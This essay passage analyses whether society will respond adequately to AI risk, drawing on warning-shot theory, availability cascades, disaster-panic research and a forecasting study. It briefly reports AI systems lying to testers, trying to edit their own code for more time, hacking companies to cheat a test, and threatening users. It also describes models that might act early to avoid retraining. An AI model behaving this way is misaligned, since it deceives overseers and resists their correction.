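Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives a more general account, which traces a civilisation's possible failures at important things to three sources.

1. The people who decide do not bear the cost of deciding badly. Yudkowsky thought that the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, at huge cost to the country, while the officials responsible had little to gain personally from changing course.
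2. Somebody has the necessary knowledge but cannot pass it on credibly. The owner of a sound used car, for instance, may struggle to sell it at a fair price because the owner of a bad one would describe it in the same words.
3. Everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, an arrangement that nobody can improve by leaving it alone. Scientists might all prefer cheaper journals, but a young scientist who gives up the prestigious ones may not get a job.

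None of these requires anyone in the system to be stupid. Cleverer scientists would also need jobs, so replacing the current ones with them would not change the journals.

All three could apply to AI. The first could apply even if, as Muehlhauser and Krueger suggested, self-preservation gives leaders a reason to be careful, because self-preservation only partly corrects the incentive. Suppose the head of a company puts the chance of disaster at 5%, and would accept a 5% chance of dying in return for enormous wealth and a place in history. Going ahead is a rational choice for that person, although it exposes eight billion others to the same risk for a much smaller share of the reward.

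The second applies to employees who see something alarming inside a company. They may not be free to publish the evidence. Outsiders also know that AI companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, so a sincere warning can resemble advertising. The third is the collective action problem that discourages any company from pausing alone.

These explanations are easier to apply after a failure than before one. Almost every institution has some officials who face no consequences for their mistakes and some knowledge that doesn't reach the people in charge, yet many institutions work tolerably well. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, such as short-term stock prices, which he thought were very hard to improve on because anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it. The book is most useful for identifying where to expect trouble, and AI does look like such a place, but readers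 can't use it to predict how bad the trouble will be.

The fire alarm essay contains a stronger claim, which Yudkowsky called the law of continued failure. He argued that if a country is incompetent enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number that anyone can read, it won't become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. A country that could respond well to the theft would have had better security in the first place. By the same reasoning, a society that is handling AI very badly today won't handle it well after a fright.

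This is partly right, but "law" is too strong. Steamboat operators were careless with boilers for years, but governments eventually made the boilers safer. Even Yudkowsky and Soares describe how NASA recovered from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and were already close to a design that worked. AI companies, by contrast, mostly retrain a misbehaving model until it misbehaves less, without finding out exactly what went wrong. That is a good reason to expect slow learning about the technical problem, but a weaker reason to expect governments to learn slowly, because they can forbid a dangerous system without knowing why it is dangerous.

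### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares named a general pattern after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the supplement. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI first, and too early. Others rightly dismiss it, given the technology at the time. By the time the technology has improved enough to make the concern reasonable, people have learned not to take it seriously.

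Their examples include AI models that lied to the researchers testing them and one that tried to alter its own code to get more time for a task. They recall that around 2010 people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. When it happened, the AI was weak and misbehaved only some of the time, often in an artificial test, and it may only have been acting out a story about a rogue AI. People could reasonably discount the first cases as contrived, and later cases were no longer news.

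The harm AI does is unlikely to grow in proportion to the danger it poses, and a system may do almost nothing alarming until it is capable of great harm. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, not a plain fact about it. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who prefers to carry on can treat the event as proof of safety. Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny, made memes of them and got used to them. Similarly, investigators of many industrial accidents find a long series of small faults that workers had noticed but tolerated because nothing bad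 had followed.

The Lemoine effect is believable, and discounting a source of repeated false alarms isn't irrational. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that it applies to *all* alarms about AI, and Coxon's resignation is a counterexample. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google over safety fears in 2023, and several researchers had since left OpenAI and Anthropic with similar warnings. The effect should have led people to ignore another resignation, but Coxon's drew far more attention than the earlier ones. Noahpinion tentatively suggested two causes, an AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem and an incident in which AI agents hacked several companies to cheat on a test. Earlier warnings may also have made people more receptive once the evidence improved. Repeating an alarm can evidently lead people either to dismiss it or to find it familiar enough to believe, and nobody seems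 to know how to predict which.

### What a warning shot has to do

A 2026 LessWrong post lists eight conditions that an event must meet to produce effective action against superintelligence. The table applies them to a pandemic started with the help of AI, one of the most discussed warning shots.

| Condition | What it requires | An AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Plausible, because safeguards against misuse are imperfect |
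| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse | Doubtful |
| Visceral | People feel its effects and don't just read about them | Yes |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to create a shared moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed before | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a real part in it | Doubtful |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful |
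| Response ready | Advocates already have a workable policy to offer | Not assessed, because this depends little on the type of event |

The pandemic meets the conditions for frightening people much better than the conditions for connecting that fear to AI. Scientists still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a pathogen's maker had used a chatbot would be harder still. An AI company's records might show it, but the company may not have kept them and would have a motive to stay quiet. Even if everyone agreed on AI's involvement, researchers would probably be using AI to develop treatments at the same time. Governments might reasonably decide to spend more on defences against pandemics, including AI ones. The emergency could occupy them for a year or two without slowing AI research much, and the chance to restrain that research might pass.

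Attribution may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. The framework requires only that people *believe* AI was responsible, and people have taken sides on COVID-19's origin despite the uncertainty. But a disputed belief is a poor basis for an expensive international agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the riskiest research on viruses continued largely unrestricted after COVID-19, although a laboratory accident could plausibly have caused the pandemic.

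Other events fail to meet different conditions. A military drone that easily beat its human opponents would clearly be the work of AI, but generals would probably want more such drones. Cyberattacks are now so common that another may surprise nobody, though they can still have a visceral effect. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the resulting shutdown led to queues and panic buying. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid were technically more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security profession, because the power came back within hours.

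The post's writers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they already want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. This doesn't make their analysis wrong, but it affects what they count as success. If a pandemic led governments to require strict safeguards and outside testing of AI models, they might call that a failure because it diverted people from a halt. Someone who thinks good regulation could make AI safe enough would call it a success. The backlash condition in particular assumes that the right response is to oppose AI development, which is what the two sides disagree about.

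The list may also set the bar too high. If an event had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of the first seven conditions, it would have only about an 8% chance of meeting them all. But strongly meeting one condition might make up for weakly meeting another, as when an event is so frightening that people don't wait for proof of its cause. There may also be many events. If there were ten independent ones, each with an 8% chance, at least one would probably meet all seven conditions. A pessimist would reply that the events aren't independent, because by the Lemoine effect each failure makes the next event easier to ignore.

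Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, which is some evidence that an event doesn't have to meet every condition. One of his two reasons was the hacking incident, which killed nobody and which most people are unlikely to have felt. But calling for a slowdown is much easier than achieving one. The post allows that governments might arrive at good policy through many small steps instead of one shock, though it doubts there is time for this.

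Opinion has also shifted somewhat on whether warning shots will come at all. An old argument held that an AI with bad goals would behave well until it was sure of winning, so people would see no failed attempts. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this reasoning now looks weaker. Developers replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its goals in the next round of training may act early and fail. Current models are also very good at some things and poor at others, so one might overrate its chances. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI could cause a visible disaster, but they expect people to draw the wrong lesson from it. Companies might say, for example, that the AI was too stupid to notice it was helping a terrorist, and that the remedy is a more intelligent one.

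Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the lesson people draw from an AI disaster depends on what they believed beforehand. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients to minimise suffering and cost. The first reports blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on.

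Under Elmore's test, which is shorter than the LessWrong framework, an event works as a warning shot if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Her example of a success is ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job in another field and start campaigning. Unlike most people, she had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation, so she knew at once what to conclude. ChatGPT worked as a warning for her even though it would do badly on several of the framework's eight conditions, since it harmed nobody when it appeared and attracted a great deal of investment in AI.

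Her view and the framework agree that having a response ready is valuable, and Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how much it can matter. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. But people who want to build AI faster, or who want rules that have little to do with the disaster's cause, can also prepare for one.

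## The view that people panic and overreact, and what disaster research shows

Elmore wants people to understand the danger from AI before a disaster, so they know what to do when one comes. Other writers think fear is the greater problem, because a frightened public demands costly rules and stops listening to experts who tell it to calm down. These writers are mostly talking about laws and habits that last for years. But "panic" also suggests people trampling each other to escape a burning theatre, and researchers who study emergencies have found surprisingly little of that.

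### How a fear spreads

In an availability cascade, a fear spreads because people keep hearing it repeated, whatever the evidence for it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They started from a finding in psychology that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Somebody who knows little about a chemical may also reasonably adopt the opinion of neighbours who seem to know more. Others privately doubt the danger but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Both habits help frightening stories spread, which makes examples easier to think of. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start this process, whether for selfish or generous reasons, "availability entrepreneurs".

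A group can go wrong in this way even if everyone in it reasons sensibly. Suppose that people announce, one after another, whether they think a chemical is dangerous. They start with no idea either way, and each has done some private research that gives the right answer 70% of the time. If the first two both call it dangerous, the third should agree even if her own research suggests that it is safe, because two findings outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so their research has no effect on what the group concludes. If the chemical is actually safe, the group has about a 16% chance of settling on the belief that it is dangerous. If a hundred people instead voted based only on their own research, the majority would almost never be wrong.

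The theory predicts complacency as well as alarm. If the chemical really is dangerous, the same arithmetic gives the group a 16% chance of deciding that it is safe. The students who sat calmly in Latané and Darley's smoky room may have been in a cascade of this sort.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste there and sold the land to the local school board. The canal overflowed in 1976, and newspapers began to report residents' fears. Lois Gibbs, a housewife, organised the residents and once took two coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported a leaked study that found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Some residents then held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation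 of 700 more families. Congress soon passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion for this. Other scientists discredited the chromosome study, and the follow-up studies that Kuran and Sunstein cite found no abnormal health trends.

Later evidence has weakened the example more than the theory. In a follow-up published in 2011, researchers from New York's health department found somewhat more premature births than expected among children born at Love Canal before the first evacuation. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns like Gibbs's often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights.

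Sunstein (2002) later argued in *Probability Neglect* that people make a related error. When a bad outcome arouses strong emotions, they think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In one experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept a painful electric shock whether the chance of receiving it was 1% or 100%. Governments that answer to such voters may spend heavily on tiny risks. But people who ignore probability may also treat a substantial risk as if it were zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein calls both overreaction and underreaction serious problems and suggests that reminders of real disasters can persuade people to protect themselves.

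### Whether fear of AI is a cascade

James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that the fear of AI is the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He thinks it comes almost entirely from something like an availability cascade, though he doesn't use the term. In his account, companies and commentators have discovered that frightening stories win attention, and the result is "a self-reinforcing cycle of warnings". He expects rules based on these fears to stifle economies and to hurt the poor more than the rich.

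Lewis's list of failed predictions includes a famine forecast in 1964, warnings about overpopulation, and a pundit's claim in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. He contrasts this last claim with the 7 million deaths from COVID-19, but that figure covers only the deaths that governments officially attributed to the disease. The World Health Organization estimated that nearly 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021, so the pundit was not far wrong. Lewis also accepts that nuclear war was a real threat to humanity's existence, so by his own account at least one alarm about a new technology was justified. Because his list includes only failed predictions, it can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false.

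The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge more forcefully in June 2023, in an essay published by his firm, a16z. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* (Guzman, 2023) described it as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen argues that every important technology from electric lighting to the internet has set off a moral panic, and that such panics may inflate a legitimate concern until serious problems become harder to deal with. He divides those who want to restrict AI into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the supporters of America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol harmful, while the bootleggers made money by selling it illegally. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the 2008 financial crisis, after which reformers wanted to break up the largest banks, but the banks shaped the new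 law and grew larger.

Andreessen has a stake in the debate, since his firm invests in technology companies that strict AI rules could harm. He says that people whose salaries depend on AI being dangerous deserve suspicion, but then so do people whose fortunes depend on AI being safe. That leaves few people to listen to, so it is better to examine the arguments, as he goes on to do. His main argument is that AI is only mathematics and code, and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and want to kill people. But the worry about AI doesn't depend on it being alive. A chess program blocks its opponent's plans without wanting anything in the human sense, and people worry that a far more capable program might block attempts to turn it off in the same way.

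Andreessen makes a better point in another essay, *Availability Cascades*, which praises Kuran and Sunstein's work and doesn't mention AI. He argues that the size of a cascade doesn't show whether its topic matters, since many important topics never start one and many trivial topics do. If he is right, showing that fear of AI spreads by repetition would not show that the fear is wrong. It would only make the number of worried people weaker evidence, because a thousand of them might be relying on the same three experts. Critics still make the charge of overreaction, and called a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, overhyped.

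The public may well be neglecting probability when it thinks about AI, but a strong reaction to a small chance of extinction isn't enough to show this. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and governments spend a great deal to prevent far fewer. Sunstein himself says in a footnote that people who cannot assign a probability to a danger might do well to focus on the worst case. AI may be such a danger, because experts' estimates of its risk differ so much, but focusing on the worst case could justify almost any precaution against almost any imaginable disaster.

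### Driving instead of flying

Overreaction can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and air travel in October was 20% lower than a year before. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of these people drove instead. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) writes that a nonstop flight carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. At that rate, a 600-mile drive would be about fifty times as risky as the flight.

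Nobody recorded how many people switched, so Gigerenzer looked for indirect signs. He found that driving increased suddenly after the attacks, especially on the rural interstate highways that people use for long journeys, and then returned to normal. His theory predicted this pattern, with driving returning to normal as the memory of the attacks faded.

| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Change on rural interstates |
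|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

In each of the twelve months from October 2001, there were also more fatal crashes than the average for that month in the previous five years. Gigerenzer estimated that an extra 1,595 people died on the roads, about six times the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked flights.

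Other researchers dispute how many of these deaths resulted from fear of flying. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a critique of an earlier version of the work, points out that national totals cannot show whether the people who died would otherwise have flown. A rough check supports this doubt. Driving grew by about two percentage points more than usual, but the extra crashes were about 4% of a normal year's total. At average risk, the additional driving would explain only about half of them. The rest may have happened because stress made people drive worse, or because something unrelated changed.

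The estimate also depends on the baseline. Gigerenzer's method gives about 340 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, while estimates that allow for other trends reach about 1,000. But a comparison of the last 20 days of September 2001 with the same days in 2000 found no clear rise in deaths. New security checks had also made flying slower, so some people may have driven because it was more convenient. The toll was probably at least several hundred, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 1,595.

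Fear doesn't always have this effect. The harm it does depends a good deal on what people can easily do instead of the thing they fear. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people, and Spaniards avoided trains for about two months. But they didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and because decades of terrorism had made people more ready to treat an attack as an ordinary risk.

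Americans who avoided flying in the first weeks had a better reason than those who still avoided it the following summer, because nobody knew at first whether more hijackings would follow.

### Closing nuclear plants

Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity that year and planned to close the rest by 2022. To estimate the effects, three economists trained a computer model on data from German power plants and used it to predict how much electricity each plant would have produced each hour if the reactors had stayed open. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022), a summary by one of the three, reports that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The main harm was air pollution from the coal.

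*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), put the cost at about $12 billion a year. According to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, this version also attributed 1,100 deaths a year to the pollution. The version they published in 2022 lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

Even the lower figure is hard to justify as insurance against an accident. Suppose a German nuclear disaster would cost €500 billion. Spending €3 billion a year to avoid one would make sense only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had one at least every 170 years or so. At €8 billion a year, the threshold is about every 60 years. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger to think the closures worthwhile.

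Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was likely to be worse than nuclear power. He thought the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run as it gives up fossil fuels. Germany built a great deal of wind and solar power, which could have replaced coal if the reactors had kept running. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fossil fuels would then have supplied about 27% of the country's electricity in 2023, rather than about 47%.

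It is less clear that panic caused the decision. Germany's movement against nuclear power began in the 1970s, and the country had passed a law in 2002 to phase it out. Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of the plants only months before Fukushima, so the decision partly restored the earlier plan. In 2015, four years after the accident, a survey found that 81% of Germans supported the phase-out, and panic is unlikely to last that long. Deschenes suggests that people could easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody could attribute a particular death to a particular coal plant. This is an example of the availability heuristic, which can shape people's judgement without panic.

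By May 2012, Japan had shut down all of its nuclear reactors, which had supplied about 30% of its electricity. To avoid blackouts, the government asked people to use less power, especially for air conditioning. The targets varied by region and year, depending largely on how much a region had relied on nuclear power. In *Energy Saving May Kill*, the economists He and Tanaka (2023) used this variation to show that hot days killed more people where the target was higher. They estimate that the campaigns caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year.

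This estimate is also in dispute. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied the higher electricity prices that followed the closures and, according to He and Tanaka, found more deaths in winter but not in summer. The results may be compatible, because prices explain only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use, and appeals to save power explain most of the rest. But that means the total depends heavily on how researchers measure the effect of those appeals.

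Neidell and colleagues argue that giving up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident has probably killed more people than the accident did. They attribute an estimated 1,232 of the accident's deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 to radiation. The evacuation may therefore have been too large or too hurried, though without any evacuation the radiation would presumably have killed more people.

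### What people do in an emergency

Enrico Quarantelli, one of the first sociologists to study disasters, began interviewing American survivors of fires, explosions and storms around 1950. He wanted to study panic but found few examples. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he defined panic as acute fear with a loss of self-control, followed by flight in which people disregard one another. Under this definition, someone who runs from a fire towards an exit and stops to help a friend is not panicking.

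Quarantelli thought panic was likely only when people believed they might be trapped and felt powerless and alone. People who know they are trapped, such as miners after a collapse, have nowhere to run, so they seldom panic. In 1963 he helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, whose researchers studied hundreds of disasters. They repeatedly found that most people stay fairly calm, look for their families and help strangers, and that neighbours usually do much of the early rescue work.

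The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, interviewed more than 1,000 survivors of the September 11 attack on the World Trade Center. It estimated in 2005 that about 17,400 people had been in the two towers when the first plane struck, and that about 99% of those below the damaged floors escaped. People mostly walked down the stairs in an orderly way and made room for the injured. Many delayed leaving to make telephone calls or gather their belongings. A few minutes before the second plane hit the South Tower, an announcement there told people that the building was safe and that they could return to their offices, and some turned back. The towers were less than half full that morning, and more crowded stairs might have tested people's patience further.

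The London bombings of 7 July 2005 killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus. In *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009), the social psychologist John Drury and his colleagues Cocking and Reicher analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, some from their own interviews and many from the press. Selfish behaviour was rare and helping was common, although most of the passengers were strangers and many thought they might die. People may be reluctant to admit their own selfishness, but that wouldn't explain why they reported so little of it in others. Some survivors used the word "panic", but often to describe screaming or fear. Drury and his colleagues think that facing the same danger made the passengers see themselves as a group.

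The evidence from shipwrecks is less flattering. Elinder and Erixson, in *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (2012), examined 18 disasters and found that women were less likely to survive than men, and passengers less likely than crew. The Titanic, where women and children did better, was an exception. Some of the difference may reflect strength, swimming ability or knowledge of the ship, but the pattern doesn't look like widespread self-sacrifice. People also die in crushes when too many press into a small space, though often those at the back cannot see what is happening at the front. Panic does occur, but it is a poor default assumption about a crowd.

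### Officials who fear a panic

Leaders often make that assumption anyway. Elite panic is officials' fear of public disorder, which leads them to withhold information or misuse force. The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess examined it in *Elites and Panic* (2008), partly through their research on the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five Americans. They argued that leaders can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, although people almost always use the word about the general public.

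After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, officials and reporters repeated rumours of mass murder in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter. Most of the rumours proved false. Two days after the storm struck, the mayor ordered police to leave search and rescue work and deal with looters. A few days later, police officers shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two. Looting and some violence did occur, but the rumours made the situation seem far worse than it was and probably delayed help.

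Officials may also delay a warning because they fear panic. During the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government had computer forecasts of where the radiation might spread but didn't publish them for more than a week. An adviser to the prime minister later said that officials had feared causing panic. Meanwhile, some people from the town of Namie sheltered for several days in a district with high radiation. In March 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had played down COVID-19 because he didn't want to create a panic.

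These officials had a reasonable concern, since warnings can do harm, as the false alarm at Johnstown in 1936 apparently did. But officials who withhold a warning are certain to leave people uninformed, and disaster researchers seldom find the panic those officials hope to avoid. They may also make people harder to calm later, once people learn that they concealed something.

### The early months of COVID-19

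COVID-19 tested these ideas on almost everyone at once, and people's conduct was mixed. In March 2020 shoppers in many countries emptied the shelves of toilet paper and pasta, and newspapers called it panic buying. Kantar, which tracks British households' purchases, found that only about 3% of people who bought dry pasta took home extraordinary quantities. The shelves emptied mainly because a great many households bought a little extra, a collective action problem that didn't require much panic. Buying extra was sensible for people who expected to spend weeks at home, and once others had started, anyone who waited risked going without.

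People also protected themselves before governments told them to. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), Goolsbee and Syverson used phone location data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by about 60% overall, but legal restrictions accounted for only about 7 percentage points of this, so most people had evidently decided for themselves to stay away.

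British officials seem to have expected less of the public. On 9 March 2020 Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, warned that if restrictions began too early, people would tire of them and find them hard to keep up. Critics called this idea "behavioural fatigue", and more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence behind it. Members of the government's group of behavioural advisers later denied that the idea had come from them. The lockdown began on 23 March, and in surveys that spring more than 90% of people said they were largely following the rules.

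The official COVID-19 inquiry reported in November 2025 that the idea of public fatigue had no grounding in behavioural science. It also cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Not all of those deaths can be attributed to concern about fatigue, which was only one of several reasons for the delay.

Whitty's worry had some basis. Researchers who followed behaviour in 14 countries found that people kept their distance somewhat less as the months passed, though they wore masks more. Fewer than half of British people with symptoms said they had isolated completely, and the rest often failed to because they needed to work or look after somebody. But a modest decline in distancing over many months was a weak reason to delay restrictions in the first few weeks, when infections were doubling every few days.

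High compliance doesn't show that the restrictions were proportionate, and it increases the harm from bad policies as well as the benefit from good ones. Some governments closed playgrounds and beaches, although the virus rarely spread outdoors, and people still argue over whether schools stayed closed for too long.

Japan's response to Fukushima is perhaps the clearest example of this. Nobody rioted over the power shortage. In the Tokyo area, where the government had asked for a 15% cut in electricity use, 71% of people surveyed said they had turned their air conditioners to a warmer setting. If He and Tanaka are right, this calm, public-spirited behaviour contributed to thousands of deaths, because the policy behind it gave too little weight to the danger of heat.

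Evidence about how orderly people are in an emergency therefore doesn't settle whether policy afterwards will be proportionate, or vice versa. The London passengers' kindness to strangers is no reason to expect Parliament to write sensible AI laws after an attack. An AI company also has no reason to infer from Germany's decision to burn more coal that the public would panic if it heard about a dangerous model.

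## How much an estimate of AI risk depends on this assumption

An estimate of AI risk can differ very widely depending on whether the forecaster expects people to neglect the danger, panic or handle it sensibly. But this assumption is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement between forecasters. Those who have spent weeks arguing about AI also disagree about how fast it will improve, what goals it will have and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

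### A simple model

Suppose that C is the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe without an adequate response, and A is the chance that the response is adequate. If an adequate response always prevents the catastrophe, then:

risk = C × (1 − A)

The table shows the risk when C is 40%.

| Chance of an adequate response (A) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% |
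| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |
| 99.7% | 0.12% |

Two people who agree about the technology can differ by a factor of ten in their estimates of the risk, if one puts the chance of an adequate response at 50% and the other at 95%. Small differences matter most among optimists, because the risk depends on the chance that people fail. An optimist who puts the chance of an adequate response at 95% when it is really 90% underestimates the risk by half, while raising that chance from 5% to 10% only reduces the risk from 38% to 36%.

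### How the model can mislead

C and A are probably not independent. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the easy case, AI improves slowly and fails in obvious ways, so C is 10% and A is 90%. In the hard case, AI improves quickly and its failures are hard to see, so C is 70% and A is 10%. The averages are still 40% and 50%, which would give a risk of 20% if C and A were independent. But the risk in this example is 32%, because people are more likely to fail when the danger is greater.

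The error can also go the other way. If greater danger frightened people into acting, so that A was 10% in the easy case and 90% in the hard one, the risk would be only 8%. Krueger's argument from self-preservation suggests this pattern, while Schubert's list of conditions for sleepwalking suggests the opposite. Schubert's pattern seems more likely, since speed, concealment and technical difficulty all make AI both more dangerous and harder to respond to. If so, an estimate of A based on humanity's general record will be too high, because that record includes many easy cases.

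Another problem is that C may already include an ordinary response, since hardly anyone imagines a future in which companies do no safety research and governments pass no laws. If a researcher's estimate of 40% for C already allows for what companies and governments would normally do, A should cover only what they do beyond that, so A will be lower. Likewise, someone who halves a published estimate of 20% because people cope with about half of such dangers may be counting the same response twice.

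The model also assumes that an adequate response removes the whole risk. If an adequate response still left a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be at least 1%, however much we trusted people to respond well.

A single percentage may also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly stars on three others. Someone asked how confident they are of rolling a star could reasonably answer one in six, but if asked whether a star could come up, they could reasonably answer four in six. CSET thinks uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness. So someone who has no idea whether A is closer to 50% or 95% might do better to report a risk of 2% to 20% than a single number in between.

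### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants included AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

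The participants argued for eight weeks, online and in video calls where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual definition because it excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but leaves billions of people alive and the economy running.

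| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group could summarise the other's main arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. It is not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them, found that the most common result was a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The survey covered only people who had finished their projects.

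Estimates moved little, but some of the movement came from changed assumptions about how people would respond to the danger. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said one reason was that governments or the public had begun to take AI more seriously. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, admitted they had mostly left regulation out of their original estimate. This omission is an example of Schubert's sleepwalk bias in an expert, although one person is little evidence of how common the bias is.

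Rosenberg and colleagues list four long-term disagreements that helped to drive the two groups apart:

- how soon AI will far exceed human abilities
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human will remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how adequately society will respond

In the simple model, different expectations about the response are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the sceptics would need an implausible amount of faith in people. If the concerned group's 20% came from a C of 40% and an A of 50%, the sceptics would need an A of 99.7% to reach 0.12% with the same C. C must be at least 20% to produce the concerned group's estimate, and even at that minimum the sceptics would need an A of 99.4%.

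But the response could still matter a lot. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 167. If the four disagreements contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 3.6, and the sceptics would only need to put A at 86%, compared with the concerned group's 50%. The equal split is arbitrary, but it shows how several ordinary differences of opinion can multiply into a very large one.

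The participants also estimated how their views would change if certain things happened by 2030. The researchers worked out the "if not" figures from the participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: AI risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: AI risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 9% / 22% | 3% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
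| US law requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
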